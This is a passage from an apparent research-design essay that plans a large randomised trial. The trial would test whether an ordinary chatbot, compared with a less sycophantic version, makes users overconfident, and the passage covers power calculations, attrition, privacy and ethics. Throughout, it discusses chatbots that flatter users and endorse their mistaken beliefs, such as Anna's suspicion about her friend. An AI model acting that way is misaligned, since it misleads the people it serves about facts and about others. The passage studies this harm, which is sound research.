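Researchers could require everyone to use their adviser for a set time each day. This gives a clear difference between groups, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that people on a schedule, who know researchers are recording them, may behave differently from people with their own reasons to talk. The requirement also removes people's choice to return to a subject, as Anna chose to do most evenings.

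The alternative is an encouragement design, in which everyone is free to use the adviser but researchers give a randomly chosen half of them a reminder or a free subscription. People behave more naturally this way. However, many will ignore the offer and others would have used the adviser anyway, so the two halves differ less in how much they use it.

For the two chatbot groups, researchers can avoid most of this problem by assigning each participant a version and letting them decide how much to use it. Anna could open her chatbot whenever she liked and would always get the same version. Only the other two groups would depend on encouragement.

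Some participants would still leave the chatbot they were assigned. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A participant who dislikes the less sycophantic version can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. Researchers should ask about outside use, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but the main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, because regrouping people by what they actually used would undo the random assignment.

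### What to ask, and when

Most questions would be checkable claims on four subjects, such as nutrition, crime, household finance and energy. Two surveys a week, with ten claims each, would collect 240 ratings per person over twelve weeks. For someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, the typical error in measured accuracy is about 14 points with ten claims and 3 points with 240. Each claim should include a date, since "burglaries fell last year" can become false in January. Some questions should have four options, so researchers can separate shared errors from shared knowledge.

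The study would also randomly assign each person two of the four subjects to discuss with their adviser, leaving the other two as that person's control topics. If overconfidence rises only on the discussed subjects, the conversations probably caused it. If it also rises on the control topics, practice with the questions may have caused the rise, or the adviser may have made people more confident in general. Practice would affect all four groups, so a rise only among chatbot users would suggest that the chatbot caused it.

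A smaller set of claims would concern the participant's own life, where a second person can confirm the answer. A participant might rate how likely it is that "my sister minded when I cancelled dinner", and the sister would privately answer the same question. In the Claude conversations described earlier, the beliefs at risk were most often about what other people think and feel, and questions about public facts cannot test those beliefs. The sister might be too polite to admit that she minded, so researchers should also ask about events, such as who cancelled the last two dinners. Some nominated people, such as Anna's friend, might refuse to take part. The study would then miss some of the worst quarrels, so researchers should report how many people declined.

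Participants would rate the claims three times before assignment, so that one unusual day doesn't set the baseline. At the end of the twelve weeks, a longer session would test how they respond to sound and faulty corrections. Researchers would then withdraw the assigned advisers and repeat the tests eight weeks later. If people are still overconfident, the effect has lasted after they stopped using the adviser. If the difference has gone, the adviser affected them only during use.

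### Linking conversations to beliefs

Chat logs can help explain any change that the belief ratings show. With participants' consent, researchers would record when each tracked claim came up, whether the chatbot endorsed it, and which facts it gave for and against it. They could also check that nobody had discussed the control topics.

Dates matter as much as content. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks suggests something more serious. Likewise, endorsing Anna's suspicion ten times in one evening is different from endorsing it once on each of ten evenings, with time in between for her to hear from someone else.

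The logs cannot replace random assignment, because users who are already convinced ask more leading questions and so receive more endorsements. Users with many endorsements would therefore differ from the others even if endorsement had no effect.

Companies hold most long-term chat data, but participants can export and donate their own histories, or researchers can build an app that stores conversations directly. A partnership with a company gives access to the real product, but outside researchers should then control the assignment list and the data, and have a written right to publish whatever they find.

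Anna's friend appears in almost all of Anna's conversations but has not agreed to be studied. One protection is to analyse the text on the participant's own device and send researchers only a code, such as "claim 14 endorsed on Tuesday". Mitchell and colleagues also mention local differential privacy, which adds random errors before data leave the device. Suppose each phone reverses its yes-or-no answer about an endorsement one time in four. If the true rate of endorsement is 40 per cent, the reported rate will be about 45 per cent, and researchers can work backwards to the true one. No single report is reliable, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from knowing what happened to any one person.

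Researchers should also keep asking for consent throughout the study, because people can't predict at the start what they will later confide. Participants should be able to withhold a conversation or leave the study. Researchers would record how many conversations each person withheld, since people may hide the ones that matter most.

### How many people

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. With two equal groups, the formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre known for trials of anti-poverty programmes, comes to

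people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 needs about 1,570 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, with 380 people per group. A study of slow belief change needs to detect smaller effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about 0.2 on preferred adviser and social satisfaction, using a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. The difference between an ordinary chatbot and a less sycophantic version of it is probably smaller, and beliefs may change less than feelings do.

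Baseline ratings reduce the number of people needed, because much of the difference between participants at the end was already there at the start. If baseline and final ratings have a correlation of r, adjusting for the baseline leaves 1 − r² of the original variance, as *Power Analysis and Sample Size Planning in ANCOVA Designs* explains. With a correlation of 0.7, 51 per cent of the variance remains, so the study needs about 800 people per group. If 30 per cent drop out, it must recruit about 1,140 per group.

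Assuming a correlation of 0.7 may be too optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* found that most correlations for patients' ratings of their own health were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Garrett and Weeks's belief scales had correlations of 0.56 to 0.58 over three months. Averaging three baseline rounds should raise the correlation, but a pilot would have to confirm this.

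People who don't follow their assignment have a larger effect on the required sample size. If encouragement changes the behaviour of only half the participants, the average difference between groups is half as large, so the unadjusted sample of 1,570 rises to about 6,300. If it changes the behaviour of one in ten, the required sample is 100 times as large, or 157,000.

The loss of power can be smaller when the people who respond to encouragement are also the ones the adviser affects most. In an example from the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, power fell from 99.7 to 64.7 per cent when half the people took up a programme regardless of how much it would affect them, but only to 90.4 per cent when those with the most to gain took it up. Nobody knows whether the people most easily swayed by a chatbot would be more likely to accept an offer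 to use one, so researchers should plan for the full loss.

| Assumptions, for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|
| No baseline adjustment, nobody drops out or switches | 1,570 |
| Baseline correlation of 0.7 | 800 |
| Baseline correlation of 0.7, 30% drop out | 1,140 |
| Baseline correlation of 0.5, 30% drop out | 1,680 |
| Baseline correlation of 0.5, 30% drop out, a quarter of the less sycophantic group switch to an ordinary chatbot | 2,990 |
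| No baseline adjustment, encouragement changes the behaviour of half | 6,300 |

J-PAL warns that overestimating take-up can leave a study badly underpowered. About 3,000 people in each chatbot group would be a sensible target. If the other two groups had 1,140 people each, a comparison between them and the chatbot users could still detect larger effects, of around 0.2 standard deviations.

No version of this trial could measure rare and severe harm. Suppose a chatbot doubles the share of people who have a psychotic episode during the study from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. To detect that, researchers would need

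7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

people per group, even if nobody dropped out. They would then expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Among 2,000 people per group, they would expect two cases and four, a difference that chance could easily produce. A company that released a new version to randomly chosen users first could supply the necessary numbers, provided that researchers had some reliable way to learn who became ill.

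### Questions that change the answers

Asking someone about a belief can change it. After rating her friend's envy for the fifth time, Anna might become more certain of her rating, or might ask her friend about it. People also tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Researchers can limit these effects by drawing most claims from a large pool and showing each claim to the same participant only once or twice.

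Researchers can also measure whether the surveys themselves change people's answers by giving a random fifth of each group no surveys between the baseline and week 12. If these people's final answers match everyone else's, the surveys had little effect. If they differ, researchers can see whether the surveys hid or exaggerated an effect of the chatbot.

Participants may also look up the answers or ask their chatbot. Short time limits would make this harder. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used a language model to reject written answers that seemed AI-generated. A long study with paid participants would need a similar check.

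### People who start at an extreme

Someone who joins the study during a quarrel may be unusually sure of her grievance that week and calmer a month later, whatever adviser she uses. This is regression to the mean, and it could make a harmful chatbot appear to calm its users. In *Just the Facts*, which included only people who rated their belief at 50 or more out of 100, ratings fell by 1.4 points even in the group that discussed unrelated subjects.

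The comparison groups deal with most of this, because random assignment puts equally agitated people in each. But *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the size of a change is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively. So if the least certain participants gain the most certainty, they were not necessarily the easiest to influence. Comparing final ratings after adjusting for the baseline avoids this problem. If baseline and final ratings have a correlation of 0.7, this method also needs about 800 people per group, instead of the 940 needed to compare changes.

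### People who leave

Suppose a chatbot raises overconfidence by 10 points in 200 of a study's 1,000 participants and leaves the other 800 unchanged. The average rise is 2 points. If half of the affected people quit the study, the average among those who remain is only 1.1 points, which understates the harm by nearly half.

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7 per cent of chatbot users did not complete all 12 sessions, and 10 per cent of the group without a chatbot missed a survey. About 11 per cent left the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. A 22-week study would probably lose more. Researchers should pay participants for completing surveys even after they stop using the adviser, and telephone a random sample of those who stop responding.

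Researchers also have to decide how to treat missing answers. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1 per cent of people left the standard conversation, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who read a single message. Costello and colleagues assumed that the people who left had not changed their beliefs, and the conversation still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than an unrelated conversation did. This assumption was cautious because it made their effect smaller. In a study of harm, it would make the harm look smaller, so it would be cautious only for researchers who claim to have found harm. Researchers who want to declare a chatbot safe should assume that the people who left were affected as badly as the worst-affected people who stayed.

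### Updates, news and friends

A company might replace its model partway through a study. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using one dated version of GPT-4o throughout, and Kirk and colleagues used an openly available model, which its developer cannot change remotely. But a fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear. If an update is unavoidable, both chatbot groups should receive it on the same day, and researchers should report the weeks before and after it separately.

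An election or a crime wave can change beliefs in every group at once. Researchers can subtract this shared change by comparing groups over the same weeks. They should also start participants in several batches, a month or more apart, so that the sixth week of chatbot use doesn't fall on the same date for everyone.

Participants can also influence one another, even when individuals are randomly assigned. If Anna has the ordinary chatbot and her brother has the less sycophantic one, she may pass on what she has heard, and his beliefs will move towards hers. If a third of the effect reaches the other group this way, a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations will look like 0.067, and the study will need more than twice as many people to detect it.

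The remedy is to assign whole groups of friends or relatives. Because friends resemble one another, each additional friend provides less new information than a stranger would. J-PAL gives the necessary increase as

1 + (people in each group of friends − 1) × correlation within the group.

With groups of four friends and an illustrative correlation of 0.1 within each group, the study needs 30 per cent more people. Researchers could also measure how much friends influence one another by giving the ordinary chatbot to everyone in some groups, half the people in others and nobody in the rest. They could then compare people with the less sycophantic version according to how many of their friends have the ordinary one. Only this comparison would show whether one person's chatbot can affect someone who never used it.

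### Average change and change within a person

The simplest statistical model predicts everyone's final overconfidence:

final score = a + b × group + c × baseline score.

Here b is the average effect of being assigned to one chatbot rather than the other. Because assignment is random, we can interpret b as a causal effect, but we can't tell from b when the change happened or whether it affected everyone a little or a few people a lot.

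A growth model also uses the weekly surveys. It estimates each person's starting point and weekly rate of change, then tests whether the average rate differs between groups. It can show whether change is steady, speeds up or levels off. Ibrahim and colleagues let starting points vary between people in their weekly models but assumed a common rate of change within each group, whereas Kirk and colleagues let both vary. Researchers need to let the rates vary to find a minority who drift while most people stay put. If the rates vary more among people using the ordinary chatbot than among those using the less sycophantic one, the effect probably differs between people, even when the average rates match.

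Researchers may also want to know whether a person becomes surer after talking to the chatbot more than they usually do. This is easy to confuse with whether people who use the chatbot often are surer than people who use it less.

| Person | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 conversations, 70% sure | 4 conversations, 74% sure |
| Carla | 8 conversations, 50% sure | 10 conversations, 54% sure |

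Ben and Carla are each surer in the week with more conversations, but Carla talks to the chatbot more than Ben and is less sure, so comparing the two suggests that conversations reduce certainty. A within-person model compares each participant only with themselves, which removes the influence of stable traits such as temperament. It cannot remove causes that change from week to week, such as a new insult from a friend, which could lead to both more conversations and more certainty. Akbulut and colleagues recommend cross-lagged models, which test whether a change in one measure predicts a later change in another, though a hidden cause could still produce both changes.

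None of these models can show that the chatbot harmed Anna in particular, because nobody can observe the same twelve weeks of her life without it.

### Assigning people to a chatbot that may harm them

Researchers can reduce the ethical problem by giving people an ordinary commercial chatbot rather than one instructed to flatter. Participants already use such products, so the trial would add little risk, and one group would receive a version that may be safer. However, using an ordinary chatbot makes the difference between groups smaller, which is one reason the study has to be so large.

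People with recent psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts should not take part. The study would then provide little evidence about those who may be most at risk, so nobody should use its results to claim that chatbots are safe for such people.

Before participants agree to take part, researchers should tell them that chatbots may side with users who are wrong and that the study compares different versions. This need not undermine the experiment, since the warning banners described earlier did not reliably weaken the chatbot's influence. Afterwards, researchers should tell everyone which version they had and give them the correct answers and the facts their chatbot left out. Akbulut and colleagues explained their study even to people who had left early, and let participants ask for their data to be deleted.

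A pilot can catch some problems before the main trial. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot was making some conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions.

The study needs one set of stopping rules for individuals and another for the whole trial. Software would flag possible signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or plans to hurt someone, and a clinician would review each flag the same day. Human review is needed because nearly four in ten of the flags for violent thoughts in the Stanford-led study of chat logs were wrong. The clinician could end a participant's use of the chatbot and arrange help, and the surveys would continue if the participant agreed.

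An independent board would compare serious events between groups at dates fixed in advance. If the board checks the accumulating data five times, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. The board should therefore set a stricter threshold for announcing an early finding about beliefs. It should be able to stop the trial for serious injury on weaker evidence, because waiting for certainty would expose more people to harm. It should not stop the trial because nothing has happened by week six, since a slow change may not have appeared yet.

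### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

With four groups, several outcomes and many weeks, some differences will look significant by chance, so researchers should publish their main test before recruiting anyone. In this design, the main test would compare overconfidence on the discussed subjects at week 12 between people using the ordinary chatbot and people using the less sycophantic one. With three equally important tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require about a third more people.

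A study with 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.1 has a margin of error of about 0.07. Its estimate could fall into one of three ranges.

| Example estimate | Range consistent with the data | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 | The ordinary chatbot makes people more overconfident |
| 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Undecided |
| 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Any average effect is smaller than 0.1 |

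If the two versions have the same effect, the top of the range will fall below 0.1 about 80 per cent of the time. A smaller study would more often be inconclusive, and people who want to call chatbots harmless might present that as good news. The 0.1 threshold is also a judgement. If overconfidence has a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 is 1.5 points, which is trivial for one person but may matter across a hundred million people.

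The other outcomes help explain the main one. The clearest sign of harm would be that people became more confident but no more accurate, as Batista and Griffiths found in their number puzzle. The harm would be more serious if participants also rejected sound corrections more often, misjudged what their relatives thought of them, or were still overconfident eight weeks after they stopped using the adviser. The signs of harm to shared facts would be that users agreed less without becoming more accurate, or that more of them gave the same wrong answers.

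If confidence and accuracy rose together, participants would have learnt something. If confidence fell equally on true and false claims, they would have become more doubtful but no better at telling the two apart. Feeling close to the chatbot would not count as harm, nor would disagreeing with most people, as long as participants still responded to good evidence.

Researchers should also name in advance any group they expect to be more vulnerable. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the conversation worked about 8 points better on women than on men, but no such difference appeared in the first experiment or in the two experiments of 2024. If a chatbot seemed to harm only men under thirty, and nobody had predicted it, researchers should test for the same effect in new participants.
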